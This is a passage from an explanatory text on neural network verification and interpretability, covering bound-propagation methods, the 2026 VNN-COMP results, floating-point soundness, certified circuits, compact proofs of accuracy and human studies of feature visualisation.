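These give ranges for the weighted sums in the next layer. To find the lowest possible value, we use the bottom of a range where the weight is positive and the top where it is negative:

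$$\begin{aligned}
n_{3,1}:&\quad 2 \times [0, 0.5] - 7 \times 0 + 1 \times [0, 0.1] = [0,\ 1.1]\\
n_{3,2}:&\quad 3 \times [0, 0.5] + 6 \times 0 - 5 \times [0, 0.1] = [-0.5,\ 1.5]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line proves that the weighted sum of $n_{3,1}$ is never negative for any of these infinitely many inputs. The second line doesn't settle whether the weighted sum of $n_{3,2}$ can be negative, because the real range may be narrower than the calculated one. Testing the single input (0, 0.1) shows that it can, since the sum there is $3 \times 0.1 - 5 \times 0.1 = -0.2$.

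Neither result shows what these neurons represent, any more than the upper limit of 3 did for the imaginary "zebra neuron".

### Linear bounds, and branch and bound

Interval bounds can't prove that the sum of $n_{3,2}$ never falls below −0.3, because their lower limit is −0.5. The sum could reach −0.5 only if $n_{2,1}$ were 0, which requires both inputs to be 0, and $n_{2,3}$ were 0.1, which requires $b$ to be 0.1. The interval method allows this impossible combination because it treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently.

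Linear bounds keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. ReLU is the only obstacle, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that is never below it. If a weighted sum $u$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $h$, then

$$\max(0, u) \;\leq\; \frac{h\,(u - l)}{h - l}.$$

For $n_{2,3}$, this gives $\max(0,\, b - a) \leq (b - a + 0.1)/2$. The sum of $n_{3,2}$ is therefore

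$$3(4a + b) - 5\max(0,\, b - a) \;\geq\; 14.5a + 0.5b - 0.25 \;\geq\; -0.25.$$

This proves that the sum never falls below −0.3, but isn't precise enough to prove the same for −0.22, which is also true.

Branch and bound finds the exact minimum by splitting the problem into cases. If $b \leq a$, $n_{2,3}$ is inactive and the sum of $n_{3,2}$ is $12a + 3b$, which is never negative. If $b \geq a$, the sum is $17a - 2b$, which reaches the overall minimum of −0.2 at (0, 0.1).

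A verifier can also split the inputs. If we cut the range of each input in half, interval bounds are enough to prove that the sum is at least 0.5 whenever $a$ is 0.05 or more. The verifier can then drop that half and keep splitting the other. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019) gives an example with zonotopes, symmetrical flat-sided shapes that enclose all the values a layer can take. One zonotope is too loose to prove the property, but the proof works with separate zonotopes for the two sides of a ReLU.

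The weakness of branch and bound is the number of cases. In this example, only one neuron in the first hidden layer could be either active or inactive. With 50 such neurons there could be $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion, although good bounds usually let the verifier skip most of them.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a problem known to be hard, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the task is to set each variable to 0 (false) or 1 (true) so that every clause is true.

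A network can represent this with one neuron for each clause and two for each variable. For the clause above, the neuron $\max(0,\, x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$ is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. One output is

$$y_1 = 1 - (\text{sum of all the clause neurons}),$$

so $y_1$ reaches 1 only if every clause is true. The network's inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so a second output checks that they are all exactly 0 or 1:

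$$y_2 = \sum_i \big[\max(0,\, x_i) - \max(0,\, 2x_i - 1)\big]$$

Each term is 0 when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If we forbid outputs with $y_1 \geq 1$ and $y_2 \leq 0$, a counterexample is exactly a solution to the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that always finished quickly would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Checking a counterexample takes only one run of the network. Nobody knows a method that works for every network and can prove just as quickly that no counterexample exists.

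NP-completeness concerns the worst case. In a 2026 competition, four verifiers solved all 100 problems in a set built from 3-SAT in this way, with up to 100 variables each. But for large networks, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the best verifiers are usually sound but not complete, so they sometimes fail to prove true statements.

Another option may be to use a similar network that is easier to verify. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* describes a theorem that for any network, there is another one, as similar to it as we like, whose robustness can be proved with interval bounds. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this network will be small or easy to find. In practice, researchers train networks to be easier to verify, and these tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones.

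### The 2026 verification competition

The best measure of what verifiers can do is an annual competition called VNN-COMP. Its benchmarks are sets of problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams entered and that there were 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools, and that the 30 benchmarks contained 553 networks and 3,618 problems.

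A tool called α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, won in both years. In the main track of 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 93.8%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

Verification tools have improved quickly on some problems. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have 300 neurons each. Verifying one property originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 of these verification problems with a time limit of 116 seconds per problem.

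The overall figure of 93.8% is a poor guide to how a verifier would do on a new network, though. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Results on other benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
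| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, yet α,β-CROWN solved every problem about it and only 61.5% of those about the tiny vision transformers. This is partly because some of the VGG16 problems let only a single pixel change, while the transformer benchmark's designers had removed problems that a simple method could solve. Attention is also harder to bound than ReLU.

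Current language models are much larger than any of these. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, has about 70 billion parameters, roughly 500 times as many as VGG16 and nearly a million times as many as the vision transformers. The strongest models today are probably even larger, though many companies don't publish model sizes.

Designers can make larger networks verifiable by designing them for it from the start. *LipNeXt* (2026) describes image classifiers that have billions of parameters and a structure that limits how quickly the output can change as the input changes. Attention has no straightforward limit of this kind, so the method doesn't apply directly to ordinary transformers.

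### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. VNN-COMP discourages wrong answers by giving 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong one. A tool that guesses gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75% of the time. The verifier nnenum earned 8,410 points by solving 841 of the 1,080 sentence problems, but it lost 8,100 for 54 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

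One entrant, SobolBox, tests networks instead of verifying them. It samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and answers "holds" if the outputs it has found stay well away from the forbidden set. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 204 of them that nobody refuted, and the organisers marked only two of its answers wrong in the whole main track. Careful testing was therefore usually right on the problems it attempted, but a user with only SobolBox's results couldn't have known which answers were wrong.

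The organisers often don't know the right answers either. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a counterexample has to produce it, but a false "holds" can go unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark, for example, a tool called ACT answered "holds" on all 200 problems, far more than α,β-CROWN proved. ACT may have been right every time, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the problems for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "holds" would probably have scored just as well.

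To catch such errors, some benchmarks contain hidden counterexamples or problems with known answers. The organisers marked one of α,β-CROWN's answers wrong on such a benchmark. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

Rounding also causes difficulty. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another found a counterexample to a slightly looser version of it, and both answers would count as correct.

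The 2026 rules require the input to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers then run the network on that input, using a fixed version of standard software. If the output is exactly within the forbidden set, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that answered "holds" gets the penalty. If the output misses the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against the other tools. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the standard software also rounds its results.

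### Choosing the property and the inputs

A correct proof is useful only if the property is worth proving. The usual property is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the network's label. The label doesn't have to be right. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used a standard method to prove robustness for 46.12% of CIFAR-10 test images, but only 35.95% of the test images were both provably robust and correctly labeled. For the remaining 10% or so of test images, the proof guarantees that the network will give the same wrong label to every nearby image.

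A proof of local robustness also covers very few pictures. In one VNN-COMP benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof that a network recognises a cow in a field after every tiny change in brightness does not show whether it recognises a cow on a beach, because that picture is far outside the set the proof covers.

Some properties cover every input that matters. In one benchmark, the property to verify is that a safety check for a control system works in every state within the system's limits. These systems have two to six inputs, each with a clear physical meaning, so an engineer can write down their complete range. A photograph has thousands of inputs, and almost all combinations of them look like noise.

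The sentence benchmark shows how much can depend on the choice of inputs. It tests classifiers that might screen messages to a chatbot, for example by recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers produced variants with the same meaning and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier's task is to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

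Such a proof covers the variants the designers thought of, along with many points in the box that may not correspond to any sentence. Another way of asking the same question could fall outside the box. The proof also covers only the small classifier and takes the language model's numbers as given. So "provably recognises this question" would be a misleading summary, even though every step of the proof is correct.

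Despite these limits, a proof about a collision-avoidance system with five inputs can cover exactly the situation that worries the engineers. But to write the property, they have to know what they want in terms of numerical inputs and outputs, and for many uses of neural networks nobody knows that.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even with the right property and the right inputs, most proofs apply to a slightly different network from the one people use, because they assume exact real numbers, while computers round.

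Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and then subtracts the same number. In exact arithmetic, the output equals the input, so a verifier can correctly prove that inputs between 0.5 and 1 give outputs of at least 0.5. But the common 32-bit format for numbers can't store the sums for these inputs, which range from 16,777,216.5 to 16,777,217. A computer using that format rounds them all to 16,777,216, so the network outputs 0.

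*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and still be wrong about the deployed one. The proof covers the methods that sound verifiers currently rely on, such as interval bounds, but it doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary networks.

Murray looked for such failures in three image classifiers with 32-bit arithmetic. Counterexamples existed for all three, but only for changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. For ordinary test images and the usual sizes of change, the search found none. When Murray altered the weights to make rounding errors large, the search found counterexamples for 24 of the 9,549 handwritten digits that the standard method had certified, and for larger shares of the images in the other two collections.

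Murray's solution is to include rounding in the proof. The standard method compares the network's margin $m$, the lead of the top label's score over another label's, with a number $L$ that limits how quickly the margin can change. If no allowed change is larger than $\varepsilon$, the label is safe whenever $m > L\varepsilon$. A larger $L$ can't account for rounding, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore subtracts two more terms:

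$$\hat m - L\varepsilon - (E_{\text{here}} + E_{\text{nearby}}) > 0$$

Here $\hat m$ is the margin the computer calculates, $E_{\text{here}}$ bounds the rounding error at the given input, and $E_{\text{nearby}}$ bounds it at every input within $\varepsilon$. Both bounds are necessary because we go from the rounded network to the exact one at the given input, then back to the rounded network at the nearby input.

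The new check rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted, but it certifies fewer inputs. The share of inputs certified fell only from 95.74% to 95.50% on MNIST digits, but from 46.12% to 18.90% on CIFAR-10. Comparing the network with a more precise run of itself gives tighter limits on the error, which raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 32.95%. Murray attributes the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the size of its inputs compared with the changes allowed. The network's size wasn't the cause, since a network of the same design lost only 1.16 percentage points on handwritten characters.

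This method works well for small networks with 32-bit arithmetic. With 64-bit numbers it loses no certifications, but with 16-bit numbers, which many large models use to save memory, Murray couldn't certify a single input. The method also doesn't cover attention or the special ways AI chips combine operations. Murray confirmed the mathematics with a proof-checking program, but the Python program that applies it hasn't been verified this way. Most other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, still assume exact arithmetic.

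## Using knowledge of components to prove properties

The verifiers in the VNN-COMP competition work directly from a network's weights and need no information about what any neuron does. Some researchers have combined proof with knowledge of components. They prove that a circuit matches its network, or use an interpretation of the components to prove the whole network's accuracy with far less computation.

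### Certifying that a circuit matches the network

A circuit can agree with a network on every tested input and still disagree on inputs between those. For example, the invented network with four hidden neurons answers "yes" if $p + q + r - 2s$ is greater than 0.5. The circuit made of $p$ and $q$ alone gives the same answers when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1. But if the inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, the two disagree at $a = b = 0.3$, where the network scores 0.6 and the circuit scores 0.

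A short proof shows that the network and the circuit give the same answers near each of the four corners. Near (0, 0), the network's score is twice the larger input, and the circuit's score is the difference between the inputs. When both inputs are below 0.25, neither score exceeds 0.5, so both answers are "no" throughout that square. A similar argument covers the other three corners.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* automates this kind of proof for small image networks. The researchers pair the whole network with a copy in which every component outside the circuit is fixed at zero, and feed both the same input. Together they form one larger network that outputs two sets of scores. The researchers then use the verifier α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two sets never differ by more than a chosen tolerance, for any input in a small region around some real images.

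To find a circuit, they start with the whole network and try deleting one component at a time, keeping each deletion that passes the check. They compared this with the same search using only sampled inputs:

| Images | Sampled circuits that held over the region | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
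| MNIST digits | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet runway views | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampling search took less than a second on average. All the certified circuits held, which the method guarantees because it rejects any deletion that can't be verified. But they were only 2% to 26% larger than the sampled circuits, so a few extra components were enough to turn a circuit that usually failed near its test inputs into one that provably didn't. A sampling search that also looked for the worst nearby inputs might have closed part of the gap with much less computation than certification.

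The same approach works for replacement values. The researchers had the verifier consider every combination of values that the removed components could take over a region of inputs, instead of just zero or an average. Circuits found with zero ablation passed this check in 38% to 58% of cases, and those found with mean ablation in 33% to 63%. Finding circuits that always passed took three minutes to an hour and a half on average.

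### Four kinds of minimal circuit

People usually want the smallest circuit that does the job, but "smallest" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* explains them with a network that combines six components by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the components are

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

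Equal values cancel in pairs, so the whole network outputs $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful here if it outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
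| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

The second example shows why deleting components one at a time can be misleading. Deleting either $v_2$ or $v_3$ from the circuit $v_1, v_2, v_3$ makes it output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which is wrong, but deleting both makes the output correct again.

This can't happen if adding components to a faithful circuit always leaves it faithful, a property called monotonicity. In that case, deleting components one at a time finds a subset-minimal circuit. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, monotonicity holds when the verifier certifies the circuit for both a region of inputs and a large enough range of replacement values.

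Monotonicity also makes it possible to search for the smallest possible circuit. Suppose a network works if $A$ works and at least one of $B$ and $C$ works. Removing $A$ breaks it, and so does removing $B$ and $C$ together. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain $A$ and at least one of $B$ and $C$, so the smallest circuits are $A$ with $B$ and $A$ with $C$. Each leaves out a backup component, so a circuit can be provably as small as possible and still be incomplete.

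### Proving accuracy with fewer operations

A circuit certificate compares two networks without using an explanation of what their parts do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using such an explanation to shorten proofs of a network's accuracy. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. Understanding the mechanism should make most of that computation unnecessary. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an interpretation by how few operations the proof needs and how close the proved accuracy is to the true accuracy.

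They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which gives $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. They worked out from the weights that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so 62 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as 60.

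| Knowledge used in the proof | Proved accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| None (run every input) | 99.92% | about $2^{47}$ |
| How the attention head divides into parts | 95.3% | about $2^{25}$ |
| What those parts do | 70.2% | about $2^{21}$ |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first. It relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. If the network is right on simplified inputs such as (10, 10, 63, 30) and (20, 20, 63, 30), it must also be right on (10, 20, 63, 30), because a mix of 10s and 20s can't do worse than the worse of those two cases. So the proof only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. The proved accuracy drops, even though the network makes no more mistakes than before, because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever one of its simplified versions might be.

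The third proof doesn't go through all combinations of three numbers. It bounds different parts of the calculation separately, so it can combine values that never occur together, as interval bounds can. Suppose the right answer's lead is $f + g$, where both depend on the largest number. For some inputs $f$ is 10 and $g$ is 0, and for the others $f$ is 0 and $g$ is 10. The lead is always 10, but adding the separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0.

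Gross and colleagues reduce this loss by moving the predictable part of $g$ into $f$ before taking the minimums. In this example, that recovers the full 10. In their work, it raised the accuracy they could prove from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations. Both proofs used the same interpretation, so a bound also depends on how skilfully someone turns an interpretation into a proof.

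Even so, the quality of the interpretation mattered. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds tended to be tighter for networks that fitted this description more closely.

### How small errors become large bounds

No interpretation captures everything a network computes, so a proof has to account for the worst possible effect of the unexplained parts. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation in which the experimenter gives those parts the most harmful values possible.

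Suppose an interpretation leaves out 10,000 small contributions to a score, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel and their sum is typically around 1 in size. Someone who can't rule out that all the signs agree has to allow for a sum of 100 in size. If the right answer leads by 5 before these contributions are added, the network is almost certainly right, but the proof fails because it has to allow for an error larger than the lead.

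Gross and colleagues had this problem when they approximated each of the matrices that determine attention. Each approximation was good, but allowing for the worst combination of errors gave a limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the proof useless.

Extra layers make this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit grows. If $K$ is the most by which a layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and $\tau$ is the new error at that layer, the total error after layer $l$ satisfies

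$$\varepsilon_l \leq K\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau.$$

With $K = 3$ and a new error of only 0.01 per layer, the limit after ten layers is about 295.

The paper applies this to small language models that write children's stories. It explains them with a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. The resulting limits are informative for individual blocks of neurons but not for the accuracy of the whole model.

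The researchers learned from the failure that much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. If one feature adds 3 to a neuron's sum and another subtracts 2, ReLU gives 1, but applying it to each feature separately gives 3 and 0. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty on such overlaps. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron then preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance in one layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. However, stronger penalties made the crosscoder less accurate.

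Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly as a way to judge explanations, though Jaburi has worked on such proofs. In 2025 they wrote that getting informative bounds for much larger models was an open problem, and the crosscoder results suggest that it still is.

### Modular addition

Most of the successful proofs concern tiny networks with an exact mathematical task. One such task is addition on a clock, where numbers start again from 0 after reaching a limit. On a clock with 59 hours, 50 + 20 = 11. Earlier researchers had explained most of a transformer that does this, but they had checked its block of neurons only by running it on every pair of numbers.

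Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained the block itself. The network represents numbers as waves, and each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the rectangles approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\!\big(0, \cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\big)\,\cos(kc + 2\phi)\, d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

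Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add, $c$ is a possible answer and $k$ is the frequency of a wave. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ equals $a + b$ on the clock, so adding the results for several frequencies picks out the right answer.

Yip and colleagues used the widths and positions of the rectangles to calculate upper limits on the error of this approximation without running the network on all the pairs. The limits were between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size. A limit of 100% or more would have been useless, so the interpretation allows a meaningful proof. But the limits were 11 to 16 times as large as the actual errors, which were only 3% to 5%. This is partly because a gap between rectangles in one place can offset an overlap next to it, and Yip and colleagues had no quick way to calculate how much.

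### When a proof fails

In a related task, a network has to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two research teams studying this task had published the conflicting explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to resolve the conflict with compact proofs.

They wrote a program that takes a network and an interpretation and builds an idealised network that follows the interpretation exactly. For each pair of rearrangements, the program calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network and how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is 8 and the difference can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must also be right. A wrong interpretation can make the proved accuracy lower than the network's real accuracy,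 but never higher.

According to one earlier explanation, each neuron treats certain groups of rearrangements alike. This was true of every network Wu and colleagues examined, but it constrained the networks' behaviour so little that the accuracy they could prove from it was always 0%. They then found that the weights also contain sets of points, such as the corners of a regular solid, and that each rearrangement moves the points in a set onto one another. If a network follows this pattern exactly, the right answer leads by the same amount for every pair, so running the idealised network once is enough to check them all.

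With this interpretation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it takes to run every pair. For about half of the networks, though, their lower bound on accuracy was 0%. They found that many of these departed from the interpretation. Some, for example, were missing neurons that should have been present. Among the 55 networks without the departures they had identified, the lower bound averaged 91.7%.

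The networks with poor bounds also had perfect accuracy, so testing their answers wouldn't have revealed the problem. Intervention experiments might not have revealed it either. The evidence for the earlier explanation included experiments that changed activations and observed the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a network that could not work as the explanation described, and the results still seemed to support it.

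So a tight bound is strong evidence for an interpretation. A failed proof shows researchers where to look for gaps, but it doesn't mean the interpretation is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned the earlier explanation into a proof.

### Checking an interpretation part by part

When a proof is out of reach, a researcher can still test every step of an interpretation instead of only its final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set four requirements for this. They need one function that translates the network's activations into the interpretation's terms, and another that translates back. Then, with high probability on a random input:

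- each intermediate result of the interpretation, run from the start, should match the network's;
- each single step should match when it begins from the network's own previous result;
- replacing the network's early stages with the interpretation's should leave the answer unchanged;
- replacing any single stage should also leave the answer unchanged.

Checking only single steps isn't enough, because their errors can accumulate, as they did in the account of induction heads.

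Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether 2-SAT problems have a solution. These are like 3-SAT problems, but with two variables in each clause. The five variables can be set in 32 ways. In their interpretation, the first block reads the clauses, 34 neurons in the second block test different settings of the variables, and the network answers "yes" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

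The first step matched on every test problem, so by the rule of three, its error rate is at most about 0.004% with 95% confidence. For the 34 neurons, Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions. The simple one lists the settings that activate each neuron. The detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent settings that make a neuron less active.

| Upper limit on the share of problems with | Simple description | Detailed description |
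|---|---|---|
| A wrong prediction of which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| A changed answer after replacing this stage | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The detailed description predicted the neurons better, but the simple one better preserved the network's answers. A researcher who measured only the answers would have chosen the simple description, which gave a poorer understanding of the neurons.

The result can also depend on how closely two intermediate values must agree. Palumbo and colleagues applied their requirements to an earlier interpretation of modular addition. One of its steps failed completely when they rounded the values to one decimal place, but matched perfectly when they treated values as equal if they had the same effect on everything that followed.

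### Guarantees about features in language models

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies verification to the sparse features that researchers use to describe language models. It tests sparse autoencoders as well as transcoders, which use sparse features to imitate what a block of neurons computes.

The researchers first checked whether the features stayed the same when they replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only about eight or nine of the 20 strongest autoencoder features remained (an intersection over union of 0.27). The synonyms also changed the model's prediction of the next word 21% of the time, so the autoencoder may not be the cause.

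A verifier then calculated an upper limit on the difference between the original activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction over a whole region of activations. The limits were large, especially in later layers. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind reduced its limit by about 90%. Even then, the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest throughout the region.

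These guarantees cover one layer at a time. The researchers drew each region around the activations produced by a sample of reworded sentences, but did not prove that the activations for every such sentence fall inside it. A guarantee for the whole model would require the regions to fit together from layer to layer, and in the middle of GPT-2 the regions were about five times too small for that.

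### Heuristic explanations

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has proposed no longer requiring proof. Its researchers want to use explanations to estimate what a network will do, assuming that quantities are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't. In the example with 10,000 small contributions, this assumption gives a typical sum of 1 instead of a worst case of 100, so a lead of 5 looks safe. If someone later finds that many of the contributions share a sign, the estimate changes.

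Such an explanation needs a different standard of quality, since it doesn't prove anything. The Center suggests "surprise accounting", which measures in bits how surprising a network's behaviour remains after the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation itself} + \text{surprise that remains}$$

Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 1,000 correct guesses, or 1,000 bits. A list of all the answers removes that surprise but takes 1,000 bits to write down, so the total is still 1,000 bits. An explanation that takes 200 bits to write down and gives each answer a 99% chance of being right leaves $1000 \times \log_2(1/0.99)$, or about 14.5, bits of surprise. This reduces the total to about 214.5 bits.

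Errors that are independent on ordinary inputs may be correlated on inputs that an attacker chose for that purpose. A heuristic explanation could justify a good deal of confidence about typical behaviour and still miss these cases.

In late 2025 the Center adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights more accurately than random sampling could with the same amount of computation. Its early results were for simple cases, such as networks with random weights, which are very different from trained language models.

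### Proofs written by AI

One obstacle to compact proofs has been the need to write a new proof by hand for each network and task. AI can now do some of this kind of mathematics. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol how many attention heads a transformer needs for a given task. The model worked for about nine and a half hours without web access and produced the main theorems. AI then translated them into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The researchers specified the problem and reviewed the theorems.

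The question came from a component test. In a network trained on modular addition, researchers could hardly tell from any single head's output whether a number was odd or even, but could tell almost perfectly from all the heads together. One of the theorems helps explain why. It concerns a transformer with one attention layer and no other blocks, whose input $x$ is a row of 0s and 1s. Each head's contribution to the final score has the form

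$$\frac{A \cdot x + b}{C \cdot x + d}, \qquad \text{where } C \cdot x + d > 0.$$

If there is only one head, the network answers "yes" when this fraction plus a constant is positive. Multiplying by the denominator doesn't change the sign, so the answer depends on whether some linear function $g(x)$ is positive. To detect an odd number of 1s in two digits, $g$ would have to be positive for (0, 1) and (1, 0) but not for (0, 0) and (1, 1). That is impossible, because for any linear function

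$$g(0,1) + g(1,0) = g(0,0) + g(1,1).$$

More generally, detecting an odd number of 1s among $n$ digits takes exactly $n$ heads. The theorem shows that no head could compute this property alone, so a researcher who tested the heads one at a time might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute it.

This theorem holds for all possible weights, so it can rule out some interpretations before anyone runs an experiment. To find out which of the remaining interpretations is true of a particular trained network, researchers still have to examine the weights or test the components.

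## Whether people predict and judge networks better afterwards

A component test improves human understanding only if someone who has seen its results can predict something they couldn't predict before. Since 2020, researchers have checked this directly by showing people, and more recently AI agents, what happens inside a network, then asking them questions whose answers are known.

### Predicting what activates a filter

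The first of these experiments studied feature visualisation, which makes a synthetic image that activates a filter as strongly as possible. A program starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation. Supporters expected these images to be more informative than photographs. For example, dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a filter responds to, but a synthetic image should contain only what activates the filter.

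*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on ten people. In each trial, a participant saw two new photographs and had to pick the one that activated a filter very strongly. The other activated it very weakly. Depending on the condition, participants had synthetic images as a guide, other photographs, or no guide at all. Both kinds of guide included images with very high activations and images with very low ones.

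Without a guide, participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. In a second experiment, with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. People who knew a lot about image networks did no better than people who didn't.

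The guide's photographs come from the simplest kind of component test, which only records activations. The rise from about 50% to 92% is therefore the clearest evidence that a component test can improve people's predictions. But Borowski and colleagues used photographs from the two extremes to make the task as easy as possible. The guide's photographs also came from the same collection as the test photographs, which may have given them an advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural images.

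Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave participants a harder task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a filter, each with a plain square covering a different part, and had to pick the copy that still activated the filter more. Someone who knows what the filter responds to should be able to tell which square hides it. The participants were 323 people recruited online and two of the researchers, and each online participant had only one kind of guide.

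| Guide | Choosing between two photographs (2020) | Choosing between two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

The synthetic images had no clear advantage here either, even though showing causes was supposed to be their strength. Neither combining them with photographs nor blurring all but the most important part of each guide photograph made a real difference.

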